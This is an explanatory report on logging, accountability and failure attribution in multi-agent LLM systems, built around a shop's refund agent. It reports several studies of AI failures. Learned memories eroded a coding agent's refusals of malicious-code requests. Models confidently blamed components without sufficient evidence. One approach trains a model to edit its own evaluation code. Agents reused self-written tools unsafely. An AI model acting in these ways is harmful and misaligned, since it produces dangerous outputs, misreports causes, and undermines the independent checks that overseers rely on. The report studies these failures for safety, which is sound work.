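According to an article on Mondaq, the framework recommends logging an agent's planning and reasoning so that people can verify them. The AI Act does not explicitly require this. Such a log would give an engineer a clue to why the component paid €40 for the lamp. The framework also recommends dividing responsibilities clearly among decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and agreeing on them with outside companies by contract.

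In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly advises organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks. The framework covers AI systems in general, so companies have to work out how the advice applies to an agent made of several components.

### Who answers for a wrong refund

To hold someone accountable, an investigator needs to know what happened and whose job it was to prevent it. The trace of the €40 refund for the cracked lamp can show most of what happened, but the shop must have decided beforehand who was responsible.

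| Question | What the record can show | What the shop must have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Which version acted? | Agent 3.2, with prompt 14, policy 9 and the memory as of 5 May | Who is responsible for each part, including a memory that the component changes itself |
| On whose instruction? | The customer's request, the shop's prompt and the memory entry that reached the model | Whose instructions the component may follow |
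| Under what permission? | Rule A-7, which allowed refunds of up to €50 | Who may set the limit and who must review it |
| Who approved it? | Nobody approved this payment, but the head of customer service had set the rule that allowed it | Whether she answers for every payment under the rule |
| Who could have stopped it? | Who had access to the off-switch, who received an alert and when they opened it | Who had to watch the component and how quickly they had to act |

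With a good trace, an investigator can answer the question about the version almost completely. To let the investigator establish who gave the instruction, the trace must also show where each piece of text came from. If the customer had written "your manager has already agreed to €40", the trace would need to show that the sentence came from her and not from the shop.

Approval is harder to establish. The head of customer service could argue that she approved small refunds under the written policy, not refunds based on a memory entry that contradicts it. The engineer who runs the memory system could reply that nobody asked the engineers to check its entries. Both may be right, and a more detailed log wouldn't settle the matter.

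A record of who could have stopped the component may also fail to show who should have. Suppose the component starts overpaying customers by €25 each on a Saturday morning. The monitoring system alerts three managers at 10:05, after 12 wrong refunds, and the component makes 48 more before one of them opens the message on Monday. The delay accounts for €1,200 of the €1,500 loss. The record shows that any of the three could have switched the component off. If one of them was on duty that weekend, that manager has to explain the delay. If the shop had no weekend rota, the record doesn't show which of the three should have acted.

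*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy the Act when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. It proposes recording the interaction as well, which would help because a stored click on "approve" doesn't show whether the reviewer saw the customer's message. But a fuller record of the weekend couldn't create a duty that the shop had never assigned to anyone. The paper's claim about the Act is an interpretation, and a regulator might accept less detailed records.

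### Limits on keeping personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't allow the shop to keep everything, though an investigator would like it to. A company may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs that data. A full refund trace contains the customer's message, which may include more than the shop asked for. If she mentions that the broken lampshade cut her hand, the log contains health information, which is subject to stricter rules.

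The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't override these limits, because Articles 19 and 26 allow exceptions under other laws, especially data-protection law. The two duties also conflict less than they seem to, because Article 12 doesn't require most companies to store any specific field. For example, the instalment component's log could refer to a customer by number and omit her address if the address played no part in the decision.

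The refund component isn't high-risk, so the shop can't use the Act to justify keeping its logs. It needs a separate reason for each use of them. If it waits 60 days for disputes, it has a good reason to keep customers' messages for at least that long. Accounting law may require it to keep payment records for years, but those records don't need to include the messages.

Keeping the message for learning is harder to justify, because a correction stays useful for as long as the policy does. The customer sent her message to get a refund, so the shop would need a legal basis for using it to train a component and would have to tell her. It could also preserve the lesson by rewriting the case as "lamp damaged, customer kept it, €15" and deleting the original.

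The customer number in the shop's hash-chained ledger is still personal data as long as the shop can look up whose it is, even if the shop stores the messages elsewhere and deletes them. The component may also have copied part of a message into its memory. If the shop records where each memory entry came from, it can find and delete that copy too, but it can't remove the message this way from a model already trained on it.

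Logs also contain data about staff. For example, the results of planted errors show which clerk missed which mistake, so the shop has to decide who may see them and for how long.

Arthur Cox reports that the Council of the EU has agreed its position on a proposal to simplify data-protection rules, so the balance may shift.

### Whether a change in learning requires new checks

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some level of autonomy and may adapt after deployment, so it treats autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties. More autonomy or more learning requires a new check only if the change amounts to a substantial modification.

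Under the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a change after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system has to pass before release. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

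A provider can therefore include learning in the approved design. Suppose the company that sells the instalment component documents that it will retrain the model every month and that at least 95% of its repayment forecasts will be correct. Retraining within that limit shouldn't require a new assessment. But if the company removed a planned staff approval and the original assessment hadn't foreseen this, the change could well be substantial, because the Act also requires human oversight.

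Small changes can add up to a substantial one. If the model starts at 97% and loses 0.4 percentage points with each monthly update, the sixth update brings it down to 94.6%. An engineer who compares each version only with the previous one might not notice the decline. The log therefore has to allow a comparison with the version that passed the assessment, as the definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 also implies. That draft includes a separate clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification.

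A memory is harder to assess because it can change every day without a new release. Documenting that the instalment component remembers past cases doesn't mean the provider foresaw an entry that leads the component to refuse everyone from one postcode. The provider would have a stronger case if it documented limits on what the memory may change and tested them regularly. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would be stricter, since even a planned change could void them.

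The other texts are weaker on this point. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for safeguards against harmful drift and biased data in systems that learn continuously, but in its introduction rather than its requirements. Singapore's four steps include limits on an agent's powers, but none is devoted to changes in how the agent learns. Because the refund component isn't high-risk, the shop could move it from a fixed prompt to continuous retraining on its own decisions without a new assessment under the AI Act.

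## Experiments on finding faults from recorded runs

Both the proposed gates and the logging laws are based on the assumption that a record helps people find out what went wrong. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by collecting records of failed runs, asking experts to mark where each one went wrong, and measuring how often a language model marks the same place. They call this task failure attribution, which means naming the component responsible and the step at which it made the mistake. The step is much harder to find.

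### A visible error three steps after its cause

Suppose a customer bought two lamps from the shop, one for €60 in March and one for €25 in May. She writes that the May lamp arrived broken and that she threw it away. The policy allows a full refund, so she should get €25, but the shop pays her €60.

| Step | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaint reader | "Lamp from the May order arrived broken" |
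| 2 | Refund component | Use order 7802 (the March order) |
| 3 | Order lookup | Order 7802: one lamp, €60 |
| 4 | Refund component | Full refund, €60 |
| 5 | Payment component | €60 paid |

The shop pays out the wrong sum at step 5, three steps after the refund component picked the wrong order. An engineer who works backwards from the payment may well stop at step 4, where the component decided on €60, and so identify the right component but the wrong step. If the engineer then rewrites the rule on refund amounts, the component will keep picking the wrong order.

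*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that component accuracy is a coarser measure than step accuracy because one component may act several times in a run. If the faulty component took two of a run's five steps, picking a step at random would identify the right component 40% of the time but the right step only 20% of the time.

### Why "cause" needs a counterfactual test

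The wrong order affects every step from 2 to 5, so an investigator needs a rule for deciding which of them is the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a counterfactual test, which asks whether the run would have succeeded if the component had acted correctly at that step:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise 0

- τ is the recorded run, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.
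- τ′ is the same run after someone replaces component i's mistake at step t with a correct action.
- Δ is 1 if the mistake was decisive.

If more than one mistake passes the test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. If the refund component had picked the May order at step 2, the lookup would have returned €25 and the customer would have received the right amount. Changing €60 to €25 at step 4 would also have worked, but they choose step 2 because it comes first.

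*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. It places the fault at the point where failure became inevitable, taking into account which component was supposed to catch earlier mistakes. If the refund component is supposed to check the order date against the complaint at step 4, then step 4 would count as the fault, because the run could still have been saved until then. A method that answers "step 2" would therefore be correct only under the earlier rule.

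The test is also hard to apply to runs with two independent faults. Suppose the payment component has a bug that doubles every payment. Correcting only step 2 would give the customer €50 instead of €25, and correcting only the payment would give her €60, so the run fails either way. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the later steps are also corrected, but an actual rerun doesn't guarantee that. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies which argue that labelling a single step often makes no sense. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes may interact.

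### The benchmarks of 2025

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Each agent corresponds to what this report calls a component. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, a general-purpose team of five agents called Magentic-One. The tasks were questions from two public test sets, and some required searching the web.

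Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named one component and one step for each failure. Each label is their judgement, from reading the logs, of what would have prevented the failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure.

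The researchers then tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the faulty component, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for identifying the faulty step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, barely above the 11.6% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps.

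*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels every error in a run, whether or not it caused a failure. Its 148 traces, in OpenTelemetry's format, came from agents that searched the web or fixed software, and contained 841 errors. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked the location and type of each error. Reviewers later checked 63 of the traces and changed 5% to 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement. It is weaker evidence than if two people had labelled the same trace independently, because reviewers who can see an existing label may be inclined to accept it.

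The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type right. For location alone, it scored 55% on the web searches and 24% on the software repairs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines that location score as the share of reported errors that match a labelled one. A model that reported one real error per trace and missed the other four or five could therefore score 100%. Length was a problem here too, as three of the eight models could not take in the full software repair traces.

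*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), classifies failures by type rather than by where they occurred. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), the researchers studied 150 traces with expert annotators and derived 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers also released more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven software frameworks.

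These labels help measure whether a change to a system reduces one kind of failure. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used them to compare small models before and after training. The share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, while the share with a design failure stayed at about 88%. But each label applies to a whole conversation, so in the refund example, a label such as "nobody verified the order" would be true but wouldn't show an engineer which step to repair.

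### Scores by late 2026

Methods have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (October 2026) found the right step in 52.7% of the failures in Who&When and the right component in 72.3%. It divides a trace into segments, works out which events depend on which, and traces how an error could have spread before it chooses a step. Part of the gain over 2025 results probably comes from its newer model, GLM-5.2.

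An experiment with parts of DeFA removed shows that tracing how errors spread helps the method find where they began. The full method included the right step among its final candidates in 83.2% of cases. With the same candidates but without the links showing how errors passed between them, the model was worse at telling the original error from its consequences, and step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

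*TRACE* (2026) reports the same difficulty. A model had to judge whether each step had introduced an error or passed it on. It found the step that introduced the error in two of ten complex traces when it judged the steps separately, and in four when it judged them together. Ten traces are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result fits the refund example, in which steps 3, 4 and 5 all look wrong on their own because they all involve the March order.

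Some of a method's accuracy may come from knowing where mistakes usually happen. If 40 of 100 failures start at step 2, a program that always answers "step 2" scores 40% without reading any of the runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports how much a method gains over a guess based on position. A method with 50% accuracy on those 100 failures would gain only 10 points. Position can't explain all of DeFA's score, since removing both of its maps of the run reduced step accuracy to 36.4%, but it might explain much of the remaining 36.4%.

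### Experiments that change the record

To test whether better records help find faults, researchers have to keep the failures and the method the same and change only what the record contains. Few have done so, but two experiments from 2026 offer fairly direct evidence.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded the full input and output of each model call. They also kept the task, the prompts, the tools and the system's design as metadata. Experts labelled the runs independently, then settled doubtful cases together. Their initial agreement, on a scale similar to the one Cemri and colleagues used, was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, so people also find the step harder to identify.

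A model that could look up parts of the trace as needed then tried to find the fault, with some of the information removed:

| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the increase from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. In absolute terms, the model found the right step in about 29 more of the 220 runs when it had the full record, and it still missed that step in more than two-thirds of the 220.

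Inputs matter because outputs show only the order of events, not what each component received. In the refund example, the complaint reader's output mentions the May order. But if the software that passed the message along cut it short, the refund component may never have received the word "May". The engineer should then repair that software, not the refund component. Chen and colleagues examined the original Who&When logs, which mostly lack inputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably find the fault in at least 21% of cases.

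In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) varied the record more precisely, using artificial faults whose origin they knew. Their 312 runs, 216 of them faulty, involved updating tickets, documents or orders. In each faulty run, one of nine components selected a valid reference to the wrong item, as the refund component did with the March order. The error took effect only when another component used the reference, and a final check revealed that the wrong item had changed.

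Five models received these runs in several forms. With the full record, they found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu also reduced the record to the generic fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions can express, such as names, statuses and links between steps. The models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly all their answers instead identified the incorrect update at the end of the run. A team that records only such fields could count its failed runs accurately without learning how to prevent them.

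In a further test on 144 of the faults, Zhu and Pu removed one kind of information at a time:

| Record | Right step, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Full record | 40–100% |
| Without the content of decisions | 0% |
| Without the data linking references to records | 9–66% |
| Without tool inputs and changes of state | 81–100% |
| Only tool data, the final check and the outcome | 0% |

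The score of zero when decisions were missing is partly a result of the experiment's design. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in which component made the bad choice, so without the content of decisions the two records were identical and nobody could have done better than guess. However, the five models also examined 218 of the real failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. They found 10% to 24% of the faulty steps with the content of decisions and none without it. Zhu and Pu had cut long inputs short in these records, which may explain why even the higher scores are below Chen and colleagues' 30%.

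Four of the five models did as well or better without the tool inputs and changes of state. Extra detail about what happened after the mistake can draw attention away from it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that filtering out irrelevant details before a model read a trace raised one method's step accuracy by 8.1 points, to 50.0%. These results support choosing what an investigator reads first, but they don't justify storing less, because nobody knows in advance which details a future fault will make relevant.

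These experiments support part of the claim that records must come first. To find where a fault began, an investigator needs the inputs and the content of decisions, and a record without them can look complete but be useless for this purpose. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that AlSayyad and colleagues make for AgentTrace, that structured logs enable "reliable failure attribution". They ran no experiment on this, and the 30% achieved with full traces in the experiments described here is far from reliable.

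### Naming a culprit without evidence

An incomplete record can also lead a model to confidently blame the wrong component. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of runs whose faults had different origins but whose visible records were identical. The only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed the models to say so.

When the records were otherwise detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Zhu and Pu then told the models to rule out other explanations before answering. This reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but did not change it for the other two. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly decline to answer more often when the evidence was sufficient, in 34.0% of those cases,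 up from 24.3%.

If a shop wants to hold someone accountable for a fault, a confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer. If the log doesn't show whether the word "May" reached the refund component, a model might still attribute the fault to that component, and the component's team would have no record to defend itself with.

### Testing a suspected step by replay

Replay lets the engineer run the counterfactual test as an experiment. The engineer restores the run at step 2, replaces order 7802 with the May order, and reruns the later steps with a stand-in for the payment service. If the customer now gets €25, the choice of order was probably the cause.

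Chen and colleagues measured how much replay helps. Their method picked out suspect steps from the full trace, then reran the system from those steps to check them. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 runs, while component accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains were much smaller than those from recording inputs and metadata. The replay changed only one step at a time, so more thorough experiments might achieve more.

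A single rerun can mislead because the model's output may differ by chance, so the engineer should repeat the run both with and without the correction, as in the earlier test of the memory entry.

Replay can also produce training data for methods that find faults. Zhu and Pu describe AgenTracer, which creates examples with known causes by injecting faults and replaying runs with changes. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples did better on Who&When than larger models.

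### What benchmarks cannot show about live systems

Most of these tests start with a run already known to have failed, but a shop has to notice the failure first. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures produced no error message, only a plausible but unusable answer. Zhu and Pu's models detected failures so easily because every run ended with a check of whether the correct record had changed, and the refund component has no such check.

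The models were often also given the right answer to the task. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, step accuracy with full traces fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. A shop usually learns the right answer only when staff review a case, so the corrections described earlier are useful for finding faults as well as for learning. Most of the benchmarks also contain few or no successful runs, so they can't be used to measure how often a method would report a fault in a correct refund.

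Scores for single failures may understate how useful these methods are in practice. Staff who find 12 wrong refunds a day and spend 27 minutes tracing each one would need more than five hours. A method that is often wrong about individual cases could still show them where to look first. On the logs from Magentic-One, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An engineer could start by reading a few of that agent's traces.

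None of these experiments compared how quickly developers found faults using more and less detailed records, or measured whether a correct diagnosis led to a lasting repair. Their only evidence about people is how long experts took to label failures and how much they agreed. A developer who knows the system might do much better than a model reading an unfamiliar trace, or might need less detail to find the same fault.

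The benchmarks that label a faulty step also look for it within a single run, but in a live system the cause may lie outside that run. When the refund component overpaid for the cracked lamp, the likely cause was a memory entry from an earlier case. Even a method that correctly identified the faulty step in that run's trace would lead an engineer only to the step that retrieved the entry or relied on it. The engineer would need the record of the run that wrote the entry to find out how it got there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain of provenance.

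## Experiments on agents that learn from their records

An engineer who traces the €40 refund for the cracked lamp to memory entry M-118 can correct or delete the entry by hand. At the higher stages of learning, software makes such changes using the agent's records. Researchers have tested this with memories that carry over between runs (stage 2), automatic changes to prompts, tools and code (stage 3), and training the model's weights (stage 4). The agents often got better at their tasks, but some got worse, and others became less safe while their scores improved.

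### Memories that repeat mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simple kind of memory that stores past cases. When a new case arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar stored cases and adds them to its prompt as examples. It then handles the case, and a rule determines whether the result is stored. The refund component might retrieve three earlier claims about broken lamps, handle the new claim the same way, and store its decision as another example.

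The experiments covered three agents, with 1,200 to 2,392 test cases each. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on connected devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases, and only the rule for adding new ones varied.

| What the agent stored | Health records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
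|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored every result than when they learned nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that someone or something has to judge records before an agent can learn from them. On health records, the agent that stored everything had 2,411 cases, while the one that stored only correct results had 1,012 and got three times as many answers right.

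Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new case resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, which helps if the stored answer is right. To measure the damage from wrong answers, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases with the correct paths filled in. Performance improved immediately. The performance gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent stored every case or only those a language model approved.

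Errors can build up when a component learns from its own decisions. Suppose the refund component retrieves one recent case for each claim. It gets 5% of claims wrong if that case was decided correctly, and 90% wrong if it was not. If the component stores every decision, its error rate will rise until a third of its decisions are wrong, because 0.05 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1/3. If staff catch 80% of the wrong decisions before the component stores them, the error rate settles at about 6%.

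The best results depended on a nearly perfect judge. Xiong and colleagues call this strict check human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each result with the known answer. Real staff would miss some errors and couldn't check every claim. If they reviewed 5% of the shop's 200 daily claims and the component stored only the decisions they approved, it would store at most ten a day.

Deleting cases can also help. Xiong and colleagues removed cases that the agent had retrieved several times with poor average results. With the strict judge, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When they also removed rarely retrieved cases, the health-records memory shrank from 1,012 cases to 248, with accuracy at 42.9%. But when a language model judged the results, deleting cases with poor results reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7%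 to 53.1%. An unreliable judge can therefore let bad cases into the memory and also cause good ones to be removed.

This method of deletion needs a record of which stored cases the agent retrieved for each task and how that task turned out.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. A stronger model might copy fewer obvious mistakes, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also tended to follow stored cases.

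### Useful memories that make an agent less safe

Checking whether an agent's results are correct can't catch every harmful memory. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work on ordinary software repairs, with no examples of malicious code, for three rounds and store strategies from its earlier attempts. They then asked it to write malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had these memories and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

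They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good feedback, so it told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models' answers were unsafe in 71.8% of cases. Telling the models to treat the memories as references and decide independently reduced this to 51.4%. A similar instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%.

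The 40 cases were designed to elicit errors from the models, so 71.8% is not an estimate of how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. But the results show that a memory can mislead an agent even when the feedback in it is real.

### Revising prompts from traces

At stage 3, software uses the agent's records to write new instructions for it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that revises the prompts of an agent with several components, without changing the model's weights. It works as follows:

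1. The program divides the example tasks into a set for producing feedback and a set for choosing between versions.
2. It runs the current version on a few tasks from the feedback set and records each component's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
3. An evaluator returns a score and, if possible, an explanation, such as an error message or a requirement that the answer failed to meet.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the trace, the score and the explanation, and rewrites one component's prompt.
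5. The program runs the new version on the same few tasks. If it scores higher, the program keeps it, records which version it came from, and tests it on the selection set.
6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

The method chooses which version to revise from those that do best on at least one task, and favours those that lead on many. The chosen version may not have the best average. One refund prompt might be best for damaged goods and another for lost parcels, and the method could revise either.

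A person can supply the explanation in step 3, so the language model could turn the staff correction for the cracked lamp into a rule about goods that customers keep.

Agrawal and colleagues used a small open model to compare this method with reinforcement learning that used 24,000 runs. Their method did 6% better on average across six tasks, and up to 20% better, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the runs. They argue that an agent can learn more from written traces than from a single number at the end of each run. That is plausible, but the two methods also change different parts of the agent, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the richer record.

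*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a related method in which the agent attempts tasks, reflects on the results, and maintains a growing collection of lessons in its prompt. Researchers with a rival method later tested it alongside other methods on three kinds of classification, such as predicting a disease from its symptoms. It averaged 40.9% accuracy, compared with 40.8% for simply showing the model every labelled example, and added about four times as much text to the prompt. On nine other datasets, it did slightly better than the simple methods.

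*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets software revise both its lessons and its method for writing them. The paper reports higher training accuracy than the system's predecessor with 4.8 times fewer runs. But in the rival researchers' comparison, the system averaged 40.0% on new cases, slightly below its predecessor. These results suggest that carefully written lessons aren't always more useful than the cases they came from.

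### Scores, summaries and full traces

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what an agent's record must contain for software to improve the agent. Its system rewrites the code around a model, called the harness, which controls what is stored, retrieved and shown to the model. A coding agent gets a folder with the source code, scores and traces of every earlier version of the harness. It searches the folder, works out why versions failed, and writes new ones. The system runs these on a set of tasks, adds the results to the folder, and repeats the process.

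For the classification tasks, Lee and colleagues varied what the coding agent could read. It always had the earlier versions' code and scores.

| Record of earlier runs | Median accuracy of new versions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and summaries written by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, the median version beat the best version from either of the other conditions. Summaries made almost no difference to the median, probably because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter. For example, a summary of 200 refund decisions might include the fact that the component overpays for damaged goods, while the traces could show that it had retrieved entry M-118 in 11 of the 12 overpayments.

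One evaluation in the study could produce up to 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), far more than a model can take in at once. The coding agent read only some of this material. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files before proposing each round of changes. This selective reading fits the finding from fault attribution that irrelevant detail can distract a model.

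Old versions of the code are useful too. In one search, the first two versions the coding agent wrote both did worse than the original. The agent noticed that both combined a structural repair with the same change to the prompt, suspected the prompt change, and tested the repairs separately. It couldn't have done this from a log that recorded only the latest version.

The comparison covers only one kind of task, and its accuracy figures come from the tasks used in the search. It also used only one coding agent, a very strong one, and a weaker agent might not be able to make sense of the traces. Still, the difference is so large that a team planning to automate its revisions should probably keep full traces, at least for the cases it uses to develop new versions.

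### Why the final test needs unseen cases

Software that tries many versions will find some that score well by luck. Suppose it writes 60 prompts for judging refund claims, each of which gets 80% of claims right in the long run, and tests each on 100 claims. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 60 will score about 89%. A shop that reports this score will expect a nine-point improvement, but the prompt will still get only 80% of claims right in the long run.

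Lee and colleagues kept separate test cases for classification, on which their selected version scored 48.6%, 7.7 points above *Agentic Context Engineering*. Most of that gain came from predicting criminal charges, and their version did slightly worse on a chemistry task. It also had the best average on nine datasets not used in the search.

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 computing tasks, TerminalBench-2, both to search for a better version and to test it. Their version completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the best human-designed version they started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They checked the code for answers copied from the tasks, but a version can fit the 89 tasks too closely without containing any of their answers.

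*HERO* (2026) reran the method with stricter rules and a different model, GPT-5, proposing the changes. The software couldn't read the evaluation examples or their answers while it searched. The original version stayed in place unless a new one did better. A shop should adopt this rule too, because an automatic process that has to make a change every time will sometimes make a bad one.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) takes a riskier approach by training one model to solve tasks, edit its own harness and repair parts of the code that evaluates it. Such repairs can be useful because evaluation code does contain mistakes. But if the refund component could edit the test its next version must pass before release, the shop could no longer treat a pass as independent evidence. A person should at least approve changes to the test.

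An unseen test set also needs requests that the agent should not handle on its own. In Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment, described earlier, the share of risky requests for which the coding agent produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. A safety warning in the step that combined answers lowered this only to 77.5%. A test made up only of new coding problems would not have revealed the increase. For the refund component, the test should include claims to refuse and claims to pass to staff.

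### Tools made for one task and reused in another

A tool that an agent writes can also be safe in one task and unsafe in the next. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive that contained a file path designed to reach outside the folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used it without the necessary checks.

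In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical data, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which could help someone identify the patients. The record of the first task would have shown that the tool worked, so an organization should test a tool again before an agent uses it for a new purpose.

Tools made from outside code are riskier still. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Asking it to check whether each project was safe raised this to 69.0%.

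### Turning traces into training data

At stage 4, a training process uses records of an agent's runs to change the model's weights. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this for existing agents with almost no changes to their code. The software can collect these records with OpenTelemetry's tracing, so instrumentation designed for finding faults can also supply training data.

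From each trace, the software extracts the calls to the model it is training. It records each call's input, its output, and a reward that measures performance. The records omit everything else, including how the agent obtained the input. Luo and colleagues do this deliberately, because reconstructing the whole run is difficult and their training method doesn't need it. But an engineer looking for a fault often needs the omitted information. A shop that keeps only the training records could train its model to make fewer wrong refunds without being able to explain why any of them happened.

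Often the only reward is for the final result, so the software has to divide credit among the steps. Luo and colleagues give every model call in a run the same reward. Training then compares several runs of the same task. In one common method:

A = (r − m) / s

- A is the advantage, which determines whether training makes the run's outputs more or less likely.
- r is the run's reward.
- m is the average reward of all the runs of that task, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

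For the customer with two lamps, the refund component looked up the March order instead of the May one. If a simulation runs her claim four times, two runs might use the May order and pay the correct €25, for a reward of 1 each, while the other two use the March order and pay €60, for a reward of 0 each. Both m and s are then 0.5, so the correct runs get an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones get −1.

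In the bad runs, training also penalises the complaint reader, which did nothing wrong. But the complaint reader wrote much the same summary in all four runs, so its penalties and rewards roughly cancel out. The choice of the March order appears only in the bad runs, so training makes it less likely. Equal credit can therefore work without anyone identifying the faulty step, given enough runs to compare. The method also requires a simulation, since the shop can't pay a real customer four times.

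More detailed rewards could speed up learning. Luo and colleagues' software can convert monitoring signals into rewards, for instance by rewarding a tool call that succeeds. For refunds, it would be a mistake to use the payment provider's confirmation as that signal. The provider confirmed the €40 refund for the cracked lamp, so training would reward an overpayment.

A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on three tasks: writing database queries, answering questions with Wikipedia, and solving maths problems with a calculator. Rewards rose steadily in all three. Software can check the answers to these tasks, whereas the shop would first need reliable judgements of its refunds.

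### Why training needs more than the text

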